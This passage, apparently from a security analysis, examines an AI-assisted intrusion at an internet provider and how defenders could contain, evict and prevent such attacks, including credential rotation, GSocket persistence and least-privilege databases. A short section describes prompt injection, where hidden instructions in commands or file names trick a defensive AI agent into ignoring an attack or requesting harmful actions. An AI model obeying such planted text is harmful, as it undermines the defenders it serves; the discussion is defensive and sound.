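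Research on agents that carry out a whole response is less encouraging. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 language models on 10 compromised cloud servers, covering five operating systems. Each model received a copy of a server's disk along with alerts and scan results, and had to report what had happened and how to repair it. The models reliably found the problems the alerts pointed to, but did much worse at finding intrusions that had raised no alert and at writing complete repair plans. None fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the 10 servers.

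The first of these results may be more relevant to containment, because an agent deciding whether to isolate a server starts from an alert and doesn't need a complete repair plan two minutes into an intrusion. The models in *SecRespond* examined a copy of a disk that no attacker was changing, so the results don't show how well agents work during a live attack. Models have improved since July 2026, and newer ones may do better.

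*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) identifies two common faults in general-purpose models used for incident response. They propose actions that look plausible but don't suit the situation, and they lose track of earlier findings as new ones pile up. The researchers tried to reduce both faults by training a model on past incidents and having it plan several steps ahead. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which models struggled with complex incidents unless they had structured reasoning, suitable tools and human help. Losing track of findings is a bigger danger in an investigation that lasts hours than in a one-minute check of a single shell.

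An attacker may also try to deceive the agent by hiding instructions in text it reads, such as commands and file names. Microsoft's 2025 report lists this method, called prompt injection, among those that attackers increasingly use against AI systems. A fixed rule that counts shells isn't vulnerable to it.

Darren Guccione, who runs the password-management company Keeper Security, told Zurier that the industry tends to chase "silver bullets", and that defensive AI can't make up for weak foundations such as accounts with too many permissions. His company sells tools for managing those permissions, but his point applies here. Preventing the database account from reading every subscriber's address would have been more useful than having an agent isolate the provider's server at minute eight.

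The FBI wants defenders to move at machine speed, but the fourth action in Countershift is to limit what AI tools can do and require a person's approval for important decisions. The two conflict if someone has to approve every isolation during an attack, but defenders can follow both if people approve the conditions beforehand and the software acts only within them. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official who now works for the security company Finite State, complains in The IT Nerd's collection that the FBI tells organisations to use AI responsibly without saying what that means. Companies still have to decide how much access an agent gets, who sets the limits and which decisions need a person's approval.

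Daws (2026) reports in *Microsoft Perception coordinates security response agents* that Perception runs automated playbooks but requires human approval for high-impact actions. Whether that is fast enough depends on which actions a customer classifies as high-impact. If isolating a web server is one of them, it has to wait for approval.

*PocketAgents* (2026) offers a stricter design. Its agents investigate and write reports in a fixed format, and separate software checks each request against a list of what that agent may ask for. Each request must specify the action, the target and its scope before anything changes on the network, so an agent can't just recommend blocking "the suspicious host". If an attacker tricks an agent into asking for the database to go offline, the request fails because it isn't on the list. Tricking the agent into ignoring an attack would still work, so a company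 should keep a simple two-sign rule running alongside the agents.

Human approval has limits too. Ryan McCurdy of Liquibase, which makes software for managing database changes, says in the same collection that approval doesn't make a change safe, because an agent with legitimate access can still cause an outage. A tired analyst who approves 20 requests a night may also stop reading them. Pre-tested actions help because the analyst only has to judge whether the alert is real, without guessing what the action will break.

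People are most useful after the server is isolated, when the seven-minute deadline no longer applies. *SecRespond* suggests that an AI agent should not decide alone whether the server can go back online. The models missed intrusions that had raised no alert, so a server they cleared could return to the network with a second web shell still on it.

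## Removing the attackers and replacing stolen credentials

Isolating the provider's servers would have kept the attackers out only while the servers stayed offline. Before reconnecting them, the provider needed to evict the attackers by closing every route they could use to return. Deleting the web shells would have closed only one of those routes.

### What deleting a web shell leaves open

| What the attackers had | How they could use it to return |
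|---|---|
| The flaw in the PHP application | Run commands on the first server again |
| The database password | Log in from any server that can reach the database |
| Other secrets the application could read | Log in to other systems as if they were the application |
| Web shells on three peer servers | Use whichever ones the defenders missed |
| The upload handler on the peer application | Plant a new web shell |
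| Native executables | Keep them running without PHP or a web server |
| The internal relay | Reach servers that have no internet route of their own |

An attacker with a stolen secret may not need to install malware on the victim's servers. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub, where programmers store code, for OAuth application secrets. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act in another service with permission, so the attackers' AI agents could use these secrets to act inside an organisation as though they were its own application.

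A deleted web shell can also reappear. In its April guidance on PHP web shells, Microsoft describes a scheduled task that recreated the script whenever someone removed it. The task also restricted the file's permissions, which made the script harder to delete.

The attackers need only one route that the defenders have overlooked. If a team has a 90% chance of closing each of the seven routes in the table, and the chances are independent, it closes all seven less than half the time:

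0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

### The order of work

The provider could have worked in this order:

1. Contain every server known to be compromised. Otherwise the attackers can watch the clean-up and undo it.
2. Preserve evidence by copying disks, memory and logs, because rebuilding a server erases what was on it.
3. List every secret the application could read. Without a list, the team will probably replace the obvious database password and forget an old key.
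4. Replace all of them, including those that nobody has seen the attackers use.
5. End active sessions. Changing a password often leaves people who have already logged in connected.
6. Search every peer server that a compromised machine could reach.
7. Rebuild the compromised servers from known-clean copies, and correct the flaws before reconnecting them.
8. Watch for the attackers' return.

In practice, several people would work on different steps at once. If the search in step 6 finds another compromised server, the team has to go back to step 1 for that machine and add its secrets to the list.

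### Replacing secrets without giving away the new ones

If the provider had changed the database password while the attackers could still run commands on the first server, the attackers could have stolen the new one while the provider thought the problem was solved. The application needs the password, so an administrator would have put the new one in the same settings file, and the attackers could have read that file again when their next login failed. They had needed up to seven minutes to find and use the first password, but the second might have taken seconds because they already knew where to look and how to decode it.

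The same thing can happen on a peer server that the defenders don't yet know is compromised. The team can cancel an old secret immediately, but should install the new one only on a server it has rebuilt or checked. Administrators should also do this work from a clean computer, because an attacker may capture any password they type on a compromised one.

The application won't work in the meantime, which matters little if its server is offline anyway. But if other applications share the same database login, they stop working too. The provider then has to choose between a wider outage and giving the new password to servers it hasn't checked.

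Cancelling a secret takes different work depending on its type:

- **Database passwords:** recent versions of Oracle's database can accept an old and a new password side by side for a set period. That is convenient for routine changes, but here the team has to end the period at once.
- **SSH keys:** creating a new key doesn't disable the old one. An administrator has to remove the old key from every server that accepts it.
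- **API keys and tokens:** the service that issued them has to revoke them. Deleting them from the settings file only stops the application from using them.
- **Signing keys:** many websites use a key to sign the cookies that keep visitors logged in. Someone who has copied the key may be able to forge a login for any visitor. Replacing it usually logs everybody out.

If the provider encoded its new passwords with the same key as the old ones, anyone who later obtained the encoded text, for example from a backup, could decode it with what the attackers already had.

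ThreatRoundup advises replacing every database password, API key and SSH key that the application could read. This is better than replacing only those the attackers are known to have read, because many companies don't log file reads. According to Antipov (2026), in *Linux, Oracle и искусственный интеллект. Рецепт массового взлома интернет-провайдера*, Microsoft advises replacing exposed secrets and checking the whole chain of trust, including configurations, databases, tokens and linked accounts.

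Replacing stolen credentials can be a lot of work. If each of the four compromised servers held 10 secrets, and three of those were the same on all four, the provider would have had 31 different secrets to replace. At 20 minutes each, one person would need more than 10 hours. The secrets that give access to the subscriber database or the network equipment should be replaced first.

### Following the trail from the first server

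In *Microsoft Links Linux Intrusion at Internet Provider to AI-Assisted Activity*, Cerrudo (2026) also urges defenders to check beyond the first affected server. At the provider, defenders can use the attackers' actions to work out where to look.

The first place to clean up is the subscriber database, which Antipov identifies as an Oracle system. Some of the attackers' logins may have failed only because the database service name was wrong, in which case they hold working passwords for those accounts. The provider should replace the password of every account they tried, as well as the one that got them in. It should also check the database for new accounts, wider permissions and scheduled jobs that its staff did not set up.

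The team should check the peer servers next. Their web logs should show requests from the first server to the upload handler. The provider knows of three web shells, but it should check every server that runs the application with that handler, and then whatever those servers can reach. If the first server could reach 12 others, including the three peers, and each peer could reach five more of its own, the team would have 27 servers to check.

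Developers also have to fix the upload handler so that it rejects scripts. The folder of uploaded files may hold documents the provider wants to keep, but copying the whole folder to a rebuilt server could put the web shell back.

Investigators may find more compromised servers in the relay's connection records. They also have to search the other servers' records for both the relay's internal address and the attackers' public one.

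The Hacker News does not report that the attackers used their network-management client on real equipment. An internet provider still has good reason to check its routers for unexpected logins and changed settings, and to replace any equipment passwords stored on the four servers.

### GSocket and the limits of patching

Three weeks before its post on the provider, Microsoft had described the danger of not fully removing attackers. *The global socket* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) reports that attackers install GSocket, a free remote-access tool that also has legitimate uses, on compromised Linux servers. They use it to keep encrypted access after the victim has patched the original flaw.

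According to Red Code's *Hackers plant GSocket on Linux servers for persistent access* (2026), the compromised server and the attacker each use GSocket to connect outward to a public relay service, which joins the two connections. The two ends find each other with a shared secret, so defenders have no attacker-owned address to block. GSocket also runs separately from the web application, so patching the application doesn't affect it.

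IntelFusions' *Hackers keep Linux server access after the bug is patched* (2026) cites Microsoft data showing that the number of devices on which Microsoft's software detected GSocket-related activity rose 356.2% between March and August 2026. The rise wasn't steady, and some of it may reflect better detection. Web applications and hosting accounted for 87.1% of the incidents Microsoft could attribute. Technology and telecommunications companies made up 22.9% of the affected organisations, second to education and research.

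Attackers often set up several ways for GSocket to restart. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks internet attacks, analysed an installer that stops and restarts GSocket every hour. A defender who ended GSocket at 2:05 would find nothing at 2:30, but it would be running again at 3:00. The installer also added the same instructions to a file that runs when the user logs in.

Microsoft therefore advises removing the tool, its startup entries and its leftover files, then checking that connections to the relay service have stopped.

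Nobody has publicly reported GSocket at the internet provider. It might have failed on the servers that couldn't open outbound connections, but it could have run on the peer that had a working route.

The GSocket cases also show that a search for recently changed files isn't enough. In one, the attackers gave a file a false, older date. In the 123-day intrusion, according to Expert Insights, web shells survived inside modified pages of a legitimate application, so a search for unfamiliar file names could also have missed them. Comparing every file with a clean copy would reveal both the misdated file and the modified pages.

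Two of the web servers in that intrusion had no endpoint monitoring, and Microsoft's responders could not work out how the first web shell got there. A lack of alerts from such a server is not evidence that it is clean. Rebuilding the server is safer than searching it thoroughly, and may take less time.

In a few GSocket incidents, the attackers also tried to gain full administrator rights through a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. An attacker with those rights can alter the tools an investigator uses on the machine. It isn't publicly known whether the attackers who broke into the internet provider had those rights.

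The provider should rebuild the server using the operating system from its supplier and the application from the developers' own copy of the code, after checking that nobody has tampered with that copy. Even a backup made the day before the first recovered command may be unsafe, because the attackers could already have been on the server. No supplier will send a patch for the custom-made application, so the provider's developers have to find and fix the flaw themselves. Otherwise, the attackers can break into the rebuilt server the same way.

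After cancelling a database login, the provider can watch for attempts to use it. An attempt means that either a forgotten program still has the old password or the attackers are trying to get back in.

### Working out which records the attackers took

Removing the attackers can't recover subscriber data they have already copied. The failed outbound connections don't rule out data theft. The attackers were running commands through the web application and adjusting to the results, so the results were reaching them somehow. Subscriber records could have left the same way, for example in the server's replies to web requests.

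Minute seven was only the start of the queries for subscriber records. Geller (2026), in *Attackers use AI to target Linux systems at key firms*, quotes Microsoft as writing that the operation "began querying" those records, and the recorded activity lasted a few hours. Investigators need the database logs for that whole period and for some time before it.

Nexo Causal reports that Microsoft's endpoint telemetry also confirmed database queries. The text of a query shows what data the attackers requested, but not what the database returned. Investigators can often work out what it returned by running the same query on a copy of the database restored to the time of the attack query.

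| What the attackers asked for | What they would get | Whose details it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| How the tables are arranged | Names of tables and fields | Nobody's |
| Record counts | Totals | Nobody's, in most cases |
| Samples | A few complete or partial records | The subscribers in the sample |
| Joined records | Linked names, addresses, phone numbers and equipment | Every subscriber in the result |

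If some queries are missing from the logs, the amount of data that left the network can set an upper limit on how many subscriber records were stolen. Suppose the compromised servers sent the attackers a total of 5 megabytes. At 300 bytes a record, that is enough for about 17,000 subscribers, or 83,000 if the attackers compressed the data to a fifth of its size. A provider with a million subscribers could then rule out the theft of the full list, but it wouldn't know whose records were stolen. The limit doesn't hold if the network records omit a route the data could have taken, such as the web server's ordinary replies.

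If the logs are complete, the provider can notify exactly the subscribers whose records the queries returned. Otherwise, it should assume the attackers took every record the database account could read, and notify all those subscribers. It can send a first warning before the investigation ends and correct the details later. Subscribers can't find out for themselves while the provider remains unnamed. Any legal deadline for telling them depends on the country, which isn't public either.

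Subscribers can't replace a home address the way they can a password, so the warning should tell them what a criminal could do with the data. For example, a caller could pose as a technician and cite their account number and equipment. A criminal could also use those details to pose as a subscriber when phoning the provider, so support staff should immediately stop accepting them as proof of identity.

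## Limiting what one compromised web server can reach

Some measures would have limited the damage at the provider even if nobody had responded to an alert, because they remove something the attackers needed, such as a readable password or a route to the internet. The provider would have needed them in place before the intrusion, though, and attackers can get around most of them.

The table estimates how each measure would have affected the three main events of the intrusion if the provider had set it up properly.

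| Measure | Subscriber query (about minute 7) | Web shells on three peers (by minute 13) | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the application off the public internet | Probably prevents it | Probably prevents them | Probably prevents it |
| Install patches promptly | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stop web applications from starting shells | May prevent it | May prevent them | May prevent it |
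| Keep secrets where the application can't read them | May limit it | No effect | No effect |
| Restrict the database account | Limits it to a few records | No effect | No effect |
| Let only listed servers contact the database | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stop scripts from running in upload folders | No effect | Prevents them | Probably prevents it |
| Separate the web servers from one another | No effect | Probably prevents them | Probably prevents it |
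| Limit outbound connections on every server | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

### Fewer public applications and faster patches

CISA advises organisations to limit the systems they expose to the internet, and to add protections where a system has to stay public. Nobody has said who used the provider's PHP application. If only staff did, the provider could have put it behind a VPN, which lets people reach internal systems after they log in. Staff would have needed an extra login, and the provider would have had to keep the VPN secure, because attackers could still reach it from the internet. If subscribers used the application, for example to check their bills, it had to stay public.

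The attackers reached the peer application's upload handler from a server already inside the network, so hiding the application from the internet would not have protected it.

CISA also advises installing security updates promptly, starting with those for the most dangerous flaws, and considering removing systems that can't be patched soon. This would not have helped with an unknown flaw in the provider's own code, for which no supplier issues patches. Patching may have mattered more in the seven similar intrusions, some of which began in widely used products such as WebLogic. But ThreatRoundup notes that Microsoft named no CVE for those either, so it isn't certain that the victims had missed a patch.

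A directive that CISA (2026) issued on 10 June requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, lists the four factors that decide the order:

- whether the system is open to the public
- whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw
- whether they can automate the attack
- how much control it gives them

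The provider's flaw would have scored high on at least two of these, because the application was public and the flaw let strangers run commands. But the ranking works only for flaws that somebody has already found, so a provider could follow the directive perfectly and still run a vulnerable application of its own.

Patching promptly may also get harder. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws that have gone unnoticed for years, according to the news site The Record. Every update takes staff time and can break something, so suppliers' patches may leave a team no time for its own code.

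For custom applications, the equivalent of patching is looking for flaws before attackers do. Language models that help attackers read unfamiliar code can also help developers review their own, and developers have the advantage of starting with all of it. They still have to fix the flaws they find, and a review that finds none doesn't prove the code is safe.

### What the application can run and read

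Antipov reports that Microsoft recommends stopping server applications from starting shells. Such a block could have stopped the provider's attackers at minute zero, whereas an alert on a new shell gives defenders a chance to respond. Linux security features can enforce the block from outside the application.

Blocking shells might not have been enough, because attackers who can run their own PHP code may not need one. The block also breaks applications that use shells for legitimate work, so the provider would have had to allow those programs or move the work to another server.

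ThreatRoundup advises owners of small websites to keep database passwords out of files the web server can read. This is difficult because the application needs the password to log in to the database. Moving the settings file out of the public web folder prevents visitors from downloading it, but someone who can run commands as the application can still open it.

Many companies use a vault, a separate system that gives secrets to programs on request. An attacker who controls the application can often make the same request, but the vault can log it. Some vaults issue temporary passwords. The provider's attackers used the password they obtained within seven minutes, so making it expire after an hour wouldn't have prevented the first query. Expiry would have blocked new logins with that password after the hour and left the provider with fewer secrets to replace.

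A better but more expensive solution is to put a small program on another machine between the application and the database. The application sends it a request, such as for the record belonging to one account number. The program checks the request, logs in to the database and returns the answer, so the application never has the database password. Attackers who took over the application could still send requests, but only the kinds the program accepts. Developers have to write and maintain this program, and the website stops working properly whenever the program fails.

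It is easier to remove secrets the application no longer needs, such as a key for a system the company replaced years ago. Developers should also keep secrets out of their source code. Microsoft found that attackers have used ARTEX to search public code for secrets.

CISA also recommends phishing-resistant multifactor authentication, a login that requires more than a password and that a fake website can't capture and reuse, such as one with a physical security key. This would have made little difference to the main events at the provider, because the attackers came in through a flaw in the application, and no person is present to touch a security key when a website logs in to its database.

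Stronger logins are still a high priority for most organisations. In an episode of the FBI's *Ahead of the Threat* podcast featuring Microsoft's deputy security chief, Sherrod DeGrippo, the host says that 97% of attacks on user accounts rely on guessing passwords. A company that based its whole plan on the provider's case would be vulnerable to those attacks.

### A database account that can't list every subscriber

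CISA advises giving every account and process only the permissions it needs, a principle called least privilege. It also advises giving public-facing systems access only to the internal resources they need. At the provider, this measure would have done the most to protect the subscriber records once the attackers controlled the web application.

A website usually needs to look up one customer at a time, so the database administrator can save that lookup as a fixed procedure and let the website's account run it without direct access to the tables. The account can then retrieve the record for subscriber 12345 but not a list of every subscriber in a town.

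The attackers looked up how the tables were arranged, counted records and joined details from different sets. Antipov adds that they checked how completely the fields were filled in. With a restricted account, the database would have rejected all of these queries, and the attackers would have had to collect records one by one.

The attackers could have automated that too, so the database also needs a limit on how fast the account can read records. With a limit of 60 subscriber records a minute, the attackers could read at most 10,800 in three hours, and a million would take them more than 11 days.

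The database, or a separate program in front of it, has to enforce the limit, because attackers who control the application can skip the application's own checks. The limit also has to cover the account's total use, because with a separate limit for each connection, the attackers can open 50 connections and read 50 times as much.

Even a strict limit is only a partial answer:

- Someone who wants one particular person's address needs only one lookup.
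- Attackers can use up the allowance, so that real customers get error messages.
- A limit low enough to frustrate a thief may be too low for a busy Monday morning.
- Staff tools often need broad searches, for example to find a caller who doesn't know their account number.

An alert on bulk reading can be stricter than the limit, because a false alarm doesn't turn customers away. Suppose the website normally reads up to 20 subscriber records a minute, or 100 in five minutes, and the alert fires at 200. Attackers could avoid it by reading only 15 a minute, but they would then get only 2,700 records in three hours. An alert alone doesn't stop the reading, so it works best when it also makes the database slow down or suspend the account.

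An alert based on the number of records returned would have missed some of the early queries at the provider. Counting all subscribers, or only those with a phone number on file, returns a single number. The restricted account is more useful here because it can't run such queries, whatever they return.

The provider could also have tied each lookup to a logged-in subscriber. A separate login service would issue a signed token, and the database would return only the record that matched it. Attackers on the web server could then have read only the records of people who logged in during the intrusion. This design suits a customer website better than a support tool, because support staff have to look up many people.

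To restrict the application's database access, developers need to find every query it uses, including any that run only at the end of the year, and rewrite those that depend on broad access. For an old application, that could take months. They also have to restrict every database account whose password the application can read. The attackers at the provider tried several accounts, and if the settings file had held the password to even one powerful account, limiting the others would have been pointless.

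### Which servers can contact the database

ThreatRoundup advises letting databases accept connections only from the application servers that need them. A firewall or the database itself can enforce a list of allowed servers. The list takes little effort to maintain, but someone has to update it whenever an application moves to another machine.

The list would not have prevented the subscriber query, which came from the application's own server. It would have helped later, when the attackers had web shells on three more servers. If those servers weren't on the list, the stolen password would not have worked from them directly. Isolating the first server would then have cut off the attackers' access to the database, at least until they found another approved server.

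### Upload folders and peer servers

A web shell works only if the web server runs it. Administrators can configure the server to treat everything in the upload folder as plain data, so that a request for an uploaded PHP file returns its text or an error. With this setting, the attackers' uploads would still have succeeded, but they could not have used the files to run commands.

This is probably the easiest measure that would have stopped the three web shells. It usually takes a small change to the web server's settings, and the same change works on every server that runs the application. It can break an application that stores its own scripts in that folder. Website software that installs its own updates needs a separate folder where it can write and run files, and attackers will look for that folder too.

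The attackers might also have saved a file outside the upload folder, or uploaded a settings file that turned scripts back on. Keeping uploads on a separate storage server without PHP avoids both problems, but costs more. Requiring a login for uploads would also help, unless the attackers had already stolen a login.

CISA also recommends segmentation, dividing a network so that a compromise in one part doesn't spread to the rest. Web servers often share one part of the network and can all contact one another, though few need to. Forty servers have 1,560 possible one-way connections between them (40 × 39). If the applications use only 30, the company can block the other 1,530.

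The first server's configuration pointed to web services on some of its peers, so the application may have needed those connections. A firewall that allowed all web traffic between these servers would also have allowed the upload. A gateway that checks each request could have let through only the pages the application uses, which would not normally include the upload handler.

Segmentation inside the network doesn't block the upload if the peer application is also open to the internet, because the attackers could have sent the same upload from outside. Fixing the upload folder is therefore a more dependable way to prevent the web shells, but segmentation also protects against attack methods nobody has thought of.

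Segmentation would probably have made the relay useless too, because the other servers had to connect to the peer that forwarded their traffic. The main difficulty is finding out which connections are necessary. A company can record all connections for a month before it blocks any, but it may still miss those used by a monthly backup or an emergency system.

### One server with a way out

Outbound restrictions need to cover every server because, as with the relay at the provider, one exception can serve all the others.

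A few forgotten exceptions are enough. Suppose attackers can reach 20 servers, and each has a 5% chance of an unnecessary route to the internet. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one has such a route is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

Cutting the chance for each server to 1% reduces the total to 18%.

Some servers need outside connections, so the company has to define each exception narrowly. ThreatRoundup recommends limiting servers to approved destinations. A server that downloads updates from one supplier should be able to reach only that supplier. If the peer at the provider had been restricted this way, it couldn't have connected to the attackers' address, and they would have had no use for it as a relay.

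A company can reduce the exceptions further by downloading updates once to an internal server and distributing them from there. That server becomes an attractive target because every other machine installs updates from it.

If a company's list of approved destinations includes an entire webhook service because its own programs use it, an attacker's account on that service can also receive data from the company's servers. Attackers abused webhook services in some of the similar intrusions. The company may need to restrict which accounts its servers can contact, but many firewalls can't check that without decrypting the traffic.

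Outbound rules also don't stop a web server from replying to visitors, so the attacker could still have taken stolen records out in those replies. The rules would have made it harder to remove large amounts of data and to control servers that had no public website.

The list needs continual updating because cloud services change their addresses often. An administrator whose update fails at midnight may allow much wider access than necessary. Exceptions are more likely to be closed again if each has an owner and an expiry date.

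### Established measures or automated defence

CISA argues that established layers of protection are now "even more important" because the frameworks use known techniques against known kinds of weakness. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, summarises the agency's position as saying that the same protections are needed more urgently.

The NCSC takes a similar view. It has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but says none of the weaknesses involved are new, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The danger is that faster and cheaper attacks leave organisations that neglect the basics less room for error.

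Others put more emphasis on speed. Rob Lefferts, who runs threat protection at Microsoft, says in CRN's *Microsoft’s Rob Lefferts On Rise Of AI Attacks* that rapid response will increasingly be necessary. GitLab's field technology chief argues for using AI agents in defence in TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*. Both work for software companies, and Microsoft sells the kind of defence Lefferts recommends.

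Microsoft's *Defending Linux in the age of AI-operated attacks*, published a month before the report on the provider, gives a more detailed argument. Microsoft says attackers can now change their scripts and programs so easily that defenders can't expect to recognise them, and that many of the attackers' tools are legitimate. It therefore wants security software to judge sequences of actions as they happen and block or disrupt the attack. The post promotes Defender, but it also calls for closing exploitable paths before an attack, which is close to CISA's advice.

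The intrusion supports CISA's main point. Old measures could have blocked the web shells and the relay, and a restricted database account would have protected most of the subscriber records. None of these required AI or a fast response. But patching and stronger logins, two of the most familiar items on CISA's list, would have done little here.

A rough calculation shows why prevention matters even to a company with fast automation. Suppose a provider has a million subscribers, and an intruder who isn't stopped has three hours to read their records. Suppose also that automatic isolation works before the first query in 70% of intrusions and fails completely in the other 30%, and that the restricted account can read at most 60 records a minute.

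| Defence | Average number of records exposed per intrusion |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000,000 |
| Automatic isolation | 300,000 |
| Restricted database account | 10,800 |
| Both | 3,240 |

Isolation would have to work in about 99% of intrusions to match the restricted account. The 70% figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one for servers like the provider's. The comparison also covers only the subscriber database, whereas isolation can protect everything else the server can reach, including systems whose accounts are still unrestricted.

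Critics are also right that organisations apply established measures too slowly. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place for AI to find. A company that needs six months to restrict its database accounts is exposed until it finishes. Automatic isolation may be quicker to introduce, so it makes sense to use it in the meantime, as long as the company still goes on to restrict the accounts.

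NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, by Dave Chismon, offers one explanation for the delay. It quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker can read a database with any method that works, but a defender who wants to restrict access to it needs developers' time, a budget and the agreement of every department that uses it. AI can help with the technical part, for example by listing the queries an application makes, but a manager still has to accept the risk that the change will break the billing system.

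The NCSC plans to use both approaches, according to Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site. "Red" AI agents would search for weaknesses, and "blue" ones would contain attacks. The red agents could speed up prevention by finding, for example, an upload folder that runs scripts or a database account with too many permissions.

The provider probably needed to check its outbound rules more than replace them. According to the FBI's podcast, the most valuable step for most organisations is closing the gap between their written policy and what they enforce. A simple script on each server, with no AI, could try every night to connect to a test address outside the network. If the peer with the working route wasn't supposed to have one, that script would have found it.
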